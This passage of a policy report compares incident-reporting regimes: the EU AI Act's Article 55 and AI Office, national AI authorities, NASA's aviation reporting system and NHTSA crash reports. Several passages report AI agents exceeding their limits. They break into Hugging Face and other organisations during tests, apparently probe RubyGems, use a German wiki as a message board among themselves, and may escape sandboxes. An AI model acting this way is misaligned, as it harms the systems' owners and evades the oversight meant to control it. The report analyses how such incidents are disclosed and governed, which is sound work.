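The Act gives reports about police systems to the most independent recipients, but these reports may also leave out the most information. When a police force tells a company and the authority about an incident, it may omit sensitive operational data. National authorities and the Commission must also consult the police before disclosing confidential information they have exchanged about such a system, if disclosure would endanger security.

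### Three national choices: Italy, Spain and Germany

Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and many were late. The preamble to the amending law lists this delay as one reason for postponing the high-risk rules. During the negotiations, Germany suggested extending the deadline. Ireland asked for further consideration of an extension, or of a pause before the Commission took late countries to court, according to a collection of comments from the Council of the EU (2026).

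**Italy** named two existing government agencies as its national authorities in a September 2025 law. The National Cybersecurity Agency supervises the market and can inspect and punish companies, while the Agency for Digital Italy oversees the bodies that certify AI systems. The prime minister appoints the cybersecurity agency's director and can dismiss him. The law also makes that agency responsible for promoting AI in cybersecurity. It therefore lacks three of the four kinds of independence: from the political executive, from the authority that punishes companies, and from any duty to promote the industry.

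Italy's data protection authority had argued in 2024 that it already had the expertise and independence the job required. The government's choice of a cybersecurity agency is defensible for triage software in a private hospital, because Article 70 does not require a data protection authority for most systems and a cybersecurity agency has engineers who can work out why a system failed. These reasons do not justify the choice for police systems, because a director whom the prime minister can dismiss would hardly meet the stricter conditions in Article 74.

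**Spain** created the Spanish Agency for the Supervision of Artificial Intelligence (AESIA) in 2023. It falls under the digital ministry, and a secretary of state from that ministry chairs its governing council. Critics could say that having a government official at the top of a supposedly independent office repeats the Austrian problem. Supporters could answer that the agency has its own legal personality, budget and specialist staff.

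AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, has prepared earlier than most for incident reports. Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides To Support Compliance* describes separate guides on monitoring high-risk systems after sale and on reporting serious incidents. The Spanish government's draft law of March 2025 would have other bodies oversee the most sensitive systems: the data protection authority for biometric and border systems, the judges' governing council for justice systems, and the electoral board for systems affecting elections.

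**Germany's** government chose the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms, energy, post and railways. The agency already checks radio equipment on the market, so it has experience tracing faulty products and ordering companies to fix them. It is a separate authority within the economics ministry's area of responsibility, and the government names its president on the proposal of a council of federal and state politicians.

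In 2021 the EU Court held that Germany had broken EU energy law because government regulations limited the agency's freedom to set the conditions for using energy networks. The ruling depended on energy law, which gives regulators a stronger guarantee of independence than Article 70 does, but it still shows that a regulator that is independent on paper may not be independent in every decision.

Germany's data protection authorities jointly argued in 2024 that they should supervise AI themselves. The government instead proposed an independent chamber inside the network agency for police, migration and justice systems. The Act allows this in principle, because it accepts another body that meets the data protection conditions. Whether the chamber meets them would depend on who appoints its members, who can remove them and whether its staff also answer to the rest of the agency. The Austrian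 case depended on similar details, even though the commission's members were already free from instructions under Austrian law.

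## European Union: reports on the largest models to the Commission's AI Office

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. They must also report to national authorities "as appropriate", which the Act doesn't define. The duty has applied since 2 August 2025, well before the Article 73 reporting duty for high-risk systems. The Commission has had the power to enforce it since 2 August 2026.

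### Which models and incidents the duty covers

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* defines this risk as one that comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, significantly affects the EU market through their reach or their harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society, and can spread widely through the products built on them. The Act presumes a model is capable enough if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53. Companies generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

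Article 55 uses the same definition of a serious incident as Article 73, and that definition does not list breaking into another company's computers as a harm. A break-in might still count if it seriously harmed property or breached EU law protecting a fundamental right, such as privacy. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face attack, but that companies may not have to report future incidents.

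### The Code of Practice's schedule

The Act says only that companies must report "without undue delay". The deadlines in days come from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that companies can use to show that they comply with the Act. The safety chapter of the Code, which the European Commission (2025) published in July 2025, gives signatories these limits for an initial report:

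| What the model led to | Initial report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft of model weights | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights | 15 days |

The reporting deadline runs from when the company learns that its model was involved, and the company must report even if it only reasonably suspects that the model caused the harm. The five-day category goes beyond the Act's own list of harms and beyond SB 53, which covers stolen weights only if somebody is hurt.

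Suppose a signatory learns on Monday 4 January 2027 that agents running on its model have broken into a hospital group's booking system. By 9 January it must send an initial report with the dates, the harm, the victims, the chain of events, the model involved, the available evidence and its own response. It must note in the report anything it doesn't yet know. It must then send updates at least every four weeks, so by 6 February and 6 March. If it resolves the incident on 15 March, its final report is due within 60 days, by 14 May. That report must analyse the root cause, including the inputs that led to the break-in and any safeguards that failed.

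An incident counts as resolved once the company has repaired the harm where possible and has assessed and reduced the related risks. The company decides when it has met this standard, but it has little reason to delay because it keeps sending updates until then. The AI Office would learn far more from these reports than Cal OES learns from California's short form.

The Code requires a company to report data on near misses only as part of a report on a serious incident, and only if they seem connected to that incident. In the invented water failure, the two-day limit would not apply because the town's water came back. The five-day limit might apply, depending on whether a "cybersecurity breach" includes an agent misusing access that its owner gave it. The Code's glossary doesn't define the term.

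Signatories also agree to look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must tell customers and users about any direct way to report an incident to the company or the AI Office. These steps could uncover incidents that a company's own monitoring missed.

#### Companies that have not signed

A company that hasn't signed the Code must still report, because the duty comes from Article 55. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that it can use other means to show that it complies. Such a company has no deadline in days, but the Commission could use the Code's schedule as a guide to what counts as undue delay.

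According to Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the Commission promises in its guidelines to place more trust in companies that sign the Code and says that others should expect more requests for information. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, while Meta was the most prominent developer outside the Code as of May 2026. If one of its models carried out a cyberattack, Meta would have to persuade the Commission that it had reported the incident quickly enough, whereas OpenAI could point to the Code's five-day reporting limit.

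### An office that both promotes and supervises AI

The AI Office is part of the Commission's digital policy department and has no legal existence apart from the Commission. The department answers to Henna Virkkunen, the executive vice-president for tech sovereignty, security and democracy. The AI Act gives the head of the AI Office no fixed term and no protection from dismissal.

The AI Office has some independence. The EU budget funds it, so it doesn't rely on fees from AI companies. EU treaties also forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, so a French or Irish minister cannot order the AI Office to ignore a report about a local company. But a politician directs the Office's work, the Commission fines the companies that report to the Office, and the Office has to promote AI. It therefore lacks three of the four kinds of independence, as South Korea's ministry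 does.

The Commission set up the AI Office in 2024 with units for AI research and innovation alongside units for regulation and safety. Fortune (2026) describes the AI Office's expansion in July as part of a strategy that combines digital regulation with economic ambition, including record investment in AI infrastructure.

The objection to this arrangement is that Virkkunen has to make European AI both successful and safe. A report about a serious failure at a European developer could embarrass her, and she directs the office that decides how hard to pursue it. She may also face pressure from outside Europe. In August, The Next Web reported that President Trump had threatened the EU with "substantial" tariffs after it fined Google in July. The Commission negotiates the EU's trade deals, so it might weigh the cost of a trade dispute before acting against an American AI company.

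The European Commission presents safety and growth as compatible. According to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, the Act gives people and businesses greater confidence in AI by helping to ensure that it is safe. On this view, an office that hid accidents would damage the market it was trying to build. The argument is reasonable over the long term, but the AI Office could still keep a single damaging report quiet without anyone losing confidence.

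The Act also sets up a scientific panel. The Commission selects its members, who must be experts independent of AI developers. If they suspect that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU, they can send the AI Office a "qualified alert". The Commission decides what to do about an alert, and the AI Office may evaluate the model as a result. Panel members can also ask the Commission to demand information from a company. But the Act gives them no automatic right to see incident reports, so they can't routinely check how the AI Office handles them.

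#### Strong powers and a small staff

The AI Office has much stronger powers than Cal OES. According to Christoph, it can demand documents, test a model with access to its source code, and require a company to fix, restrict or withdraw it. The Commission can also impose fines, with the same cap as for many other breaches of the Act.

These powers may make companies more guarded in their reports. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes the Commission's assurance that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but questions whether this will hold in practice. The assurance also does not rule out using the report as evidence. A policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), recommends testing safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for reporting early and candidly.

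The AI Office may not have enough people to use its powers fully. Christoph describes the unit for models with systemic risk as small and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. After the summer's incidents, Michael McNamara, who co-chairs the European Parliament's working group on AI, said the office needed more staff and resources, according to Dnes.bg's *ИИ агенти отвлякоха германска страница, скриха се от хората*.

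### What the public can obtain

Incident reports to the AI Office fall under the confidentiality rules in Article 78. Neither the Act nor the Code requires anyone to publish them. Signatories agree to publish summaries of their safety frameworks and risk assessments where necessary to deal with systemic risks, but these summaries don't have to describe individual incidents.

A journalist can still request a report under the EU's access-to-documents law, Regulation 1049/2001, which lets any EU citizen or resident request a document that the Commission holds, even if a company wrote it. The Commission has 15 working days to answer and can take another 15 in exceptional cases. If only part of a document is sensitive, the Commission must release the rest.

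The Commission must refuse access to a document if disclosure would undermine public security, however strong the public interest in it. The exceptions for commercial interests and investigations don't apply if there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. A report on how agents escaped from a sandbox could plausibly fall under all three exceptions.

The EU Court of Justice has protected some documents from other industries more than others. In *Commission v EnBW* (2014), it allowed the Commission to presume that the documents in a cartel file were confidential without examining each one. In *PTC Therapeutics v EMA* (2020), it upheld the EU medicines agency's decision to release a report on a clinical trial, because the company hadn't shown specifically how the release would harm it. An AI incident report might resemble the clinical report when it arrives, but become more like a cartel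 document if the Commission opens an investigation. The medicines case also suggests only that the Commission could choose to release a report over a company's objections, not that a journalist could force it to.

If the Commission refuses, the journalist can ask it to reconsider. After a second refusal, she can sue in the EU's General Court or complain to the European Ombudsman, whom the European Parliament elects. The Ombudsman can inspect the report and recommend its release, but cannot order it.

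Requests for Commission documents can take years to resolve. In 2022 the Ombudsman criticised the Commission's handling of a journalist's request for text messages between its president and the head of the drug company Pfizer, but the Commission did not release any. The New York Times requested the messages separately and sued, and in 2025, three years after its request, the General Court annulled the Commission's refusal. An incident report released after such a delay could inform historians and future lawmakers, but it would come too late to help another developer avoid the same accident.

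Members of the public can't use the AI Office's complaints tool to allege that a company failed to report under Article 55, because the tool excludes the rules for general-purpose models (Help Net Security, *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU*, 2026). A company that builds products on another company's model can complain about the model's provider through a separate channel. Engineers, contractors and other insiders can report anonymously through a secure inbox, so the AI Office can learn of incidents that a company hasn't disclosed.

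### Which of the summer's incidents reached the AI Office

OpenAI told the Commission about the Hugging Face attack. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed the notification on 23 July but gave no details, according to Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. Anthropic also told the Commission that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. Commission officials said both companies had informed them before the incidents became public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies reported before the Commission could fine them for failing to do so.

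It is less clear whether OpenAI reported an incident on DseWiki, a German website for programmers. Between 11 May and 2 July, OpenAI's agents used the site as a message board, leaving one another results and hints. Researchers counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). When journalists asked about the wiki on 7 September, Regnier confirmed that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI, but would not say when it had arrived.

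The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* took Regnier to mean a report about the wiki. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* said on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported that incident. Regnier's quoted words don't name the incident, so he may have been referring to the report on Hugging Face. If the AI Office published even a list of the reports it had received, with dates, readers wouldn't have to guess which one he meant.

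The Next Web noted that OpenAI's leaders knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed the incident publicly. Without the date, outsiders can't judge whether any report on the wiki came "without undue delay".

The Commission was clearer about RubyGems, an online software registry that OpenAI's agents targeted in May. A spokesperson told Euractiv that OpenAI had not filed a formal report. Independent researchers had revealed the incident and said the agents tried to exploit a newly discovered security flaw. OpenAI replied that its agents had carried out harmless tasks and that it couldn't confirm the researchers' claim. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI might be interpreting "serious incident" narrowly.

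That interpretation may be correct, because nobody has shown measurable harm from the wiki incident, and OpenAI disputes that its agents attacked RubyGems. Outside researchers found both incidents. As with Cal OES, a more independent AI Office would not necessarily have learned of them sooner.

### The first requests for information

On 1 September the Commission confirmed that it had sent more than 30 AI providers formal requests for information, according to ABC Color. The requests concerned cybersecurity, safety and copyright, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (Nemko Digital, 2026). Virkkunen said some developers had not received a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. In October she said the Commission was also asking whether companies ran their models in environments the models couldn't break out of, according to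 *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026).

Constantin also cites a Euronews report that OpenAI and Anthropic received requests for information about the summer's hacks. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Commission can make a simple request or issue a formal decision, and which one it used is not publicly known, according to Hardwareluxx's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web in August said that refusing a request or giving misleading answers can by itself lead to a fine.

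If the Euronews report is right, the AI Office has already judged a company's account of an incident inadequate and demanded more, which SB 53 doesn't empower Cal OES to do. As in California, legal powers may have mattered more than independence. But both companies are American, and an incident at a European developer whose success the Commission wanted would be a harder test of the AI Office's double role.

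OpenAI and Anthropic may be able to argue that the Act didn't apply to the summer's incidents. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. Some lawyers say this exclusion covers the incidents because they began in internal tests. A Commission official told Euronews that the Act could apply if a model escaped its test environment and affected the EU market.

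Article 55 gives the Commission some support. It requires companies to reduce risks from "the development" of their models as well as from their sale and use, in the wording quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Swissinfo reports that the Hugging Face attack involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced model awaiting release. If Sol was already on the market, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on the exemption. But OpenAI said the model chiefly responsible was an internal one it had never released, according to The Next Web.

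If the lawyers are right, OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission about the break-ins voluntarily, and another company would not have to report a similar test failure. GovAI recommends that reporting rules explicitly cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, and require independent investigations of the most serious ones. By mid-October the Commission had not found a breach or imposed a fine over the summer's incidents.

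## Aviation: confidential reports held by NASA instead of the regulator

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) collects voluntary reports of near misses and mistakes from pilots, air traffic controllers and others in American aviation. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry and can fine pilots or suspend their licences, pays for the system. The space agency NASA receives the reports, removes the names and publishes many of them. The FAA first tried to run a similar programme itself, but most aviation organisations opposed it. The move to NASA therefore gives some evidence on whether it matters who receives safety reports.

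### Why pilots did not trust the FAA

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia on its way to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks before, a United crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That crew told United, which warned its own pilots. According to an earlier NASA newsletter, the FAA also heard about the near miss, but there was no accepted way to warn pilots at other airlines.

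The FAA responded with a reporting programme for incidents after 30 April 1975. In the circular that announced it, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the FAA promised not to discipline anyone involved in an incident if one of them reported it within five days. The exceptions were accidents, crimes, reckless flying, gross negligence and wilful misconduct.

The reports went to FAA headquarters. A pilot who wanted anonymity had to request it on the form, and the FAA promised it only as far as the law permitted. Eisenbraun (1980), in *The Aviation Safety Reporting System*, traces the opposition partly to an earlier FAA study of near collisions. People who had supplied information for that study believed the FAA had manipulated some of it and left some out. They were also reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could punish them.

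The FAA had other conflicts of interest. Because it ran air traffic control, many reports would contain criticism of its own staff, procedures and equipment. Until 1996 it also had a legal duty to promote civil aviation.

In August 1975 the FAA signed an agreement for NASA to receive and analyse the reports. NASA couldn't punish pilots, and its Ames Research Center in California already had a group studying human error in flying. Aviation organisations agreed to recommend the new system after the FAA accepted that the database would not identify airlines or aircraft models. Linda Connell, a former director of ASRS, thought that naming NASA in the rules, rather than just a third party, built trust, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. NASA began accepting reports on 15 April 1976.

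NASA's advantage was its independence from the FAA, the authority that punished pilots and that many of the reports criticised. It still relied on the FAA to fund the system, and it was not independent of the political executive, because the president appoints and can dismiss its head.

### How NASA handles a report

Eisenbraun describes a pilot who approached Las Vegas on a moonless night in the 1970s. A controller told him he could descend to 3,500 feet at his own discretion. Worried about the mountains, he asked at least three times for the minimum safe altitude before the controller told him it was 4,800 feet. The pilot landed safely and reported the incident to NASA.

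A pilot today can file such a report online or by post. NASA's staff first check whether it describes an accident or a crime, because ASRS does not handle either. They also look for urgent hazards and deal with those first.

An analyst with experience in the relevant part of aviation then reads the report and may telephone the pilot. In 1979, analysts wanted to call back about 16% of the people who filed reports and reached roughly 70% of those. These calls can show why a pilot made a mistake, which accident investigators often cannot learn if the crew has died. But in *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, Reynard, who directed ASRS, writes that analysts may not contact anyone else to verify the account and that ASRS doesn't have the resources to investigate incidents. In the Las Vegas case, NASA would not have asked the controller for his version.

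The analyst removes the names of people and companies and anything else that might identify them. NASA date-stamps the part of the form that identifies the pilot and returns it to the pilot as proof of filing. NASA keeps no copy, so it has no name to give the FAA.

If the report describes a hazard that someone could fix, NASA can send an alert to the FAA, an airport or another responsible body. The Las Vegas report was the second to describe the same danger. NASA told the FAA, which changed its procedures there.

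NASA cannot order anyone to act on an alert. *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System Quarterly Report Number 76-1* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) records that NASA received 108 responses to the 130 alerts from the first three months. In 51 cases somebody had taken new action or planned to, and in another 19 a solution was already under way. In 27 cases the alert lacked enough information, contained apparent errors, or led to a study that found no problem with the system. The remaining 11 were still under investigation or outside the FAA's responsibilities.

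NASA publishes a selection of Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) reports, without names, in an online database that anyone can search. It also reprints extracts in a monthly newsletter so that pilots can learn from one another's mistakes. Because the public can read many of the reports, ASRS gives little support to laws that withhold AI incident reports in full.

### Limited protection from punishment

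The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) says that the agency will not use a report to ASRS, or information derived from it, to take action against anyone, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. NASA sends accident reports to the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents, and reports of crimes to the Department of Justice. The FAA also receives both kinds of report, with the names still attached.

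The FAA may also learn of a violation from another source, such as a controller who saw the aircraft on radar. It can then investigate and formally find that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if all of these conditions are met:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the pilot lacked the necessary skill or qualifications.
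- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation of its rules for an incident in the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that he or she sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when he or she learned or should have learned of it.

Until July 1979, the protection was broader, and one timely report covered everyone involved in the incident. The FAA's head, Langhorne Bond, wanted to end the waiver of penalties because he thought it let people escape punishment for violations that others had witnessed. He said the waiver had blocked 116 cases against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, while the FAA had completed 324. He also complained that one airline had given its pilots blank forms and told them to file one whenever they might have broken a rule.

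Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the FAA, replied that the agency had caused much of the problem itself. In about 28% of the blocked cases, the FAA had not asked NASA within the 45-day limit whether anyone had filed a report. Aviation groups also feared that pilots would stop reporting. The two sides compromised by keeping the waiver but limiting it to the person who filed. Reynard thought the broader version would eventually have ended both the waiver and ASRS.

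NASA had no control over the waiver, because only the FAA could promise not to punish people who filed reports. The FAA therefore still influenced whether people filed, even though the reports went to NASA. Congress and the aviation organisations had to defend the FAA's promise.

### Whether the change of recipient raised reporting

Eisenbraun cites congressional testimony from 1979 that reports increased about tenfold when NASA took over the programme from the FAA. The claim is hard to check because he gives no count for the year the FAA ran it. NASA was receiving more than 5,000 reports a year by 1979, so a tenfold increase would imply roughly 500 in the FAA's year.

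The increase probably didn't come from the waiver, because the FAA had already offered much the same one in 1975. But when NASA replaced the FAA as the recipient, it also gave firmer guarantees of anonymity, and aviation organisations that had opposed the FAA's programme urged their members to take part. The effects of these changes are hard to separate, since the organisations supported the system partly because NASA would run it.

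An earlier FAA programme suggests that protection from punishment matters too. The FAA collected reports of near collisions from 1968 to 1971 but withdrew immunity after about a year. Reports then fell so sharply that it abandoned the programme. The FAA received the reports throughout, so a change of recipient can't explain the fall. Reynard concluded that a system might succeed without waiving penalties, but not if the authorities could use the reports themselves as evidence.

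NASA's ASRS received 1,464 reports in its first three months. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) gives an annual figure of 32,000, up from about 3,000 at the start. NASA now generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month and has received over 2.3 million in total.

The increase in reports does not mean that flying has become more dangerous. More people may be flying, more may know about ASRS, or filing may have become easier. Airlines can also send NASA copies of reports from their internal systems. The 1979 compromise gave each person involved in an incident a reason to file separately, so one event can produce several reports.

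The share of reports from air traffic controllers has also fallen, from 34% of a sample from the first three months to 3% of the 8,846 reports in February 2026. Controllers now have a separate programme for reporting safety problems, which may explain much of the fall. The drop in NASA's figures is therefore not good evidence that controllers have become far less likely to notice mistakes.

Researchers also cannot use ASRS to calculate how often a particular mistake happens, because they don't know how many people made it without reporting it and NASA does not verify the reports. Even so, two credible accounts of the same bad instruction at Las Vegas were enough to justify a warning. Similarly, a few detailed reports about an AI system could reveal a dangerous fault.

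### The office that investigates accidents in public

The United States handles aviation accidents differently from the mistakes that pilots report to NASA. Airlines and other operators must immediately notify the NTSB of an accident or certain serious incidents, such as a fire in flight. The NTSB investigates and publishes its evidence, the cause it considers most probable and its recommendations. It withholds some material, including cockpit audio recordings, but can publish the relevant parts of the transcript.

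When the NTSB began work in 1967, it was part of the Department of Transportation, as was the FAA. Congress separated the board from the department from April 1975, reasoning that investigators might need to criticise government agencies and could not do that properly from inside one. The NTSB can't fine an airline or change a safety rule. The department must answer the board's recommendations within 90 days, but it can reject them if it gives reasons.

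The president nominates the NTSB's five members and the Senate confirms them. They serve five-year terms, and no more than three may belong to the same party. The law allows the president to remove a member for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In May 2025 President Trump dismissed the vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, before his term ended. The law therefore gives the NTSB more independence than NASA, but may not guarantee that independence in practice.

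The board still needs to be independent even though it publishes its reports. Outsiders can criticise the reports, but investigators choose which witnesses to interview and which parts of the wreckage to test. If they failed to collect some evidence, publishing the rest might not reveal the omission.

### Europe's compulsory reports

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, requires pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and others in aviation to report events that may pose a significant risk to safety. They normally have 72 hours to report to their employer or to a public authority. An employer that receives a report has another 72 hours to inform the authority. The regulation also requires voluntary reporting systems for events outside the compulsory list.

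EU countries can let their national aviation regulator receive the reports, unlike in the American arrangement, or they can choose their accident investigators or another independent body. The EU doesn't always separate the recipient from the regulator, but it restricts what anyone can do with the reports. Officials may not use them to assign blame or for any purpose other than improving aviation safety.

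Governments generally may not bring proceedings over inadvertent violations they learn of only because someone reported them, though national criminal law can still apply. Employers also may not punish staff for what they report. These protections do not cover wilful misconduct, or anyone who shows both a severe disregard for an obvious risk and a profound failure of professional responsibility.

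Reynard worried that compulsory reports would be more numerous but more superficial. The EU's approach can reduce that problem because it gives pilots who must report some protection from the consequences. This weakens the argument that confidential reports must go to an office without enforcement powers, although the protection depends on the authorities' willingness to honor it.

EU reports are much less open than NASA's. Each EU country must publish an annual safety review and may publish anonymised reports. In *RTL Nederland* (2024), Dutch journalists had requested information about Flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over Ukraine in 2014. The EU Court of Justice held that neither the public nor the media had a right to information from the reports. The public could still learn about the crash from the investigation that the Dutch Safety Board had already published.

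### What AI can borrow from aviation

Sean McGregor, who created the AI Incident Database, introduced it in 2021 by observing that mature industries such as aviation record their failures in databases. Bommasani and colleagues similarly point to the near misses and equipment malfunctions that governments learn about in other fields. These comparisons support collecting incidents, but they don't establish that AI companies should have the confidentiality that pilots have.

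ASRS handles near misses and leaves accidents to the NTSB, while SB 53 mostly covers events that have already done harm. If an AI system killed someone, the closest American aviation precedent would be a public investigation, not a confidential report to NASA. An agent that escaped its sandbox without hurting anyone would be closer to the near misses reported to ASRS.

Pilots and AI companies also have different reasons to avoid reporting. A pilot may fear losing a licence, and the FAA can remove much of that fear by waiving the penalty. A large AI company may worry more about lawsuits, lost customers or new regulation, and waiving SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would do little to ease those worries. The protection for pilots excludes deliberate violations, so a similar rule would not cover many corporate decisions, such as releasing a model despite a known fault.

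Pilots also choose whether to report to ASRS, whereas AI companies have a legal duty to report. The EU's aviation rules are a better comparison here, but they mainly protect individual workers. An AI law could adopt that protection for engineers while letting the authorities punish their employer.

Removing names hides the source of a report better in aviation than in AI, because many more people could have written it. In February 2026, NASA received 4,695 reports from airline and air taxi pilots alone. Only a few companies train the largest AI models, so their identities are harder to hide. California's anonymised summaries have the same problem. Anyone who followed the news in 2026 would recognise OpenAI in a report about agents that used a German programming wiki as a message board, even without the company's name.

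An office that receives AI reports may also need different powers from NASA's. Pilots are often the best source on why they made a mistake, so telephoning them can be very useful. Much of the evidence about an AI agent's actions is in the company's computer records. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends collecting an agent's messages, connections to other systems and records of its actions. It also warns that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a slow attack. An office that could only telephone the company would depend on it to preserve the evidence and describe it correctly.

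NASA's alerts might be easier to copy. Different companies' models can have the same weakness, just as several airlines can fly the same dangerous approach. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that a system for sending outside researchers' findings to affected companies could also carry information about incidents. If one company discovered a new way for agents to escape a sandbox, the receiving office could warn other developers without naming that company.

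The closest AI counterpart to a pilot is probably an engineer at an AI developer. There are more engineers than companies, and engineers can report voluntarily and may know about near misses that never reach the company's lawyers. SB 53 protects some of them if they report to the attorney general, who can sue their employer. A research body that can't sue could take less serious reports, remove the names and look for patterns. But an engineer's description of an unreleased model might reveal the employer, and the employer might then identify the engineer if only a few people had seen the fault.

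## Automated cars: crash reports that regulators publish

NASA removes the names of people and companies before it publishes a pilot's report. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US federal vehicle safety regulator, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) require reports about automated cars and publish them with the manufacturer's name. In October 2023 the taxi company Cruise left the worst part of a crash out of its reports to NHTSA, so the case is a test of how much public reporting can reveal.

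### The federal reporting order

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The order applies only to the companies it names, which number 106 according to NHTSA's May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The order covers two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the software in a driverless taxi, does all the driving in at least some conditions. A Level 2 driver-assistance system can steer and control speed together, but a human driver must stay engaged.

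A company must report a crash on a public road if the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and if the crash had one of these results:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an inflated airbag, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | Reportable | Reportable | 5 days |
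| A tow truck removes a vehicle | Reportable | Not reportable | 5 days |
| Other property damage | Reportable if damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Not reportable | 15th of the next month |

These thresholds are harder for a company to dispute than SB 53's, because an airbag either inflated or didn't. The five-day deadline starts when the company hears of the crash, even if only from an unverified claim in a news article. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), a company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, up to a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. NHTSA can also demand more information and investigate whether the vehicle has a defect.

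The third amendment took effect on 16 June 2025 and eased the reporting requirements. It removed a one-day deadline for the most serious crashes, added the $1,000 threshold, and ended the requirement to send updates at fixed intervals when a company has nothing new to add. NHTSA estimates that companies will spend 19,208 hours a year on the reports, down from 31,319.

### What companies may withhold

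NHTSA updates the public data every month. It lets companies claim confidentiality for only three parts of a report: the version of the driving software, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of what happened. NHTSA reasoned that police and its own crash databases already make the other kinds of information widely available.

The narrative matters most to an outside reader. Without it, a reader might learn that a company's car hit a cyclist, but not whether the car failed to brake or the cyclist ran a red light. To withhold text, the company ticks a box and brackets the passages it considers confidential. NHTSA replaces all of these passages with a redaction notice in the public version. The company must justify its claim to NHTSA's lawyers, who can reject it, but NHTSA may publish the redacted version before they rule.

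Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces a report from Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in California, about a collision in April 2026. The narrative describes the lanes and the other car's movements, with only details such as the day and the road numbers redacted. At least some companies can therefore publicly describe a crash without revealing how their software works, which weakens any general claim that narratives are trade secrets.

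When NHTSA asked for comments in 2026, several organizations raised concerns about access to the data or its accuracy, including Consumer Reports, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the transport departments of Virginia and Texas. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from giving confidential business information to anyone else, including state governments. A state road authority may therefore see the same redacted narrative as a journalist. NHTSA promised to keep reviewing whether it could release more.

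NHTSA also declined to require independent verification, because that would delay the reports. Instead it compares them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints.

### California's reports and what researchers found in them

Until April 2026, a manufacturer testing automated cars in California had to tell the DMV within 10 days about any collision that damaged property or hurt someone, according to Justia's *California Code of Regulations*. The DMV posts each report on its website as a separate document. It had received 915 reports by 9 January 2026 (California DMV, 2026).

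Alam, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Collision Patterns and Reporting Blind Spots*, used a ChatGPT model to extract data from 970 of these reports, dated between October 2014 and March 2026. The largest group was rear-end collisions involving a stopped automated car (266 crashes, or 27.4%). The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) cites an earlier study, which found that 58% of crashes reported from 2018 to 2022 were rear-end collisions. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first counts only crashes involving a stopped automated car.

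An automated car can cause a rear-end collision by braking hard for no good reason, even if the driver behind appears to be at fault. NHTSA investigated Cruise's cars for this kind of braking and closed the case in 2024 after a software recall.

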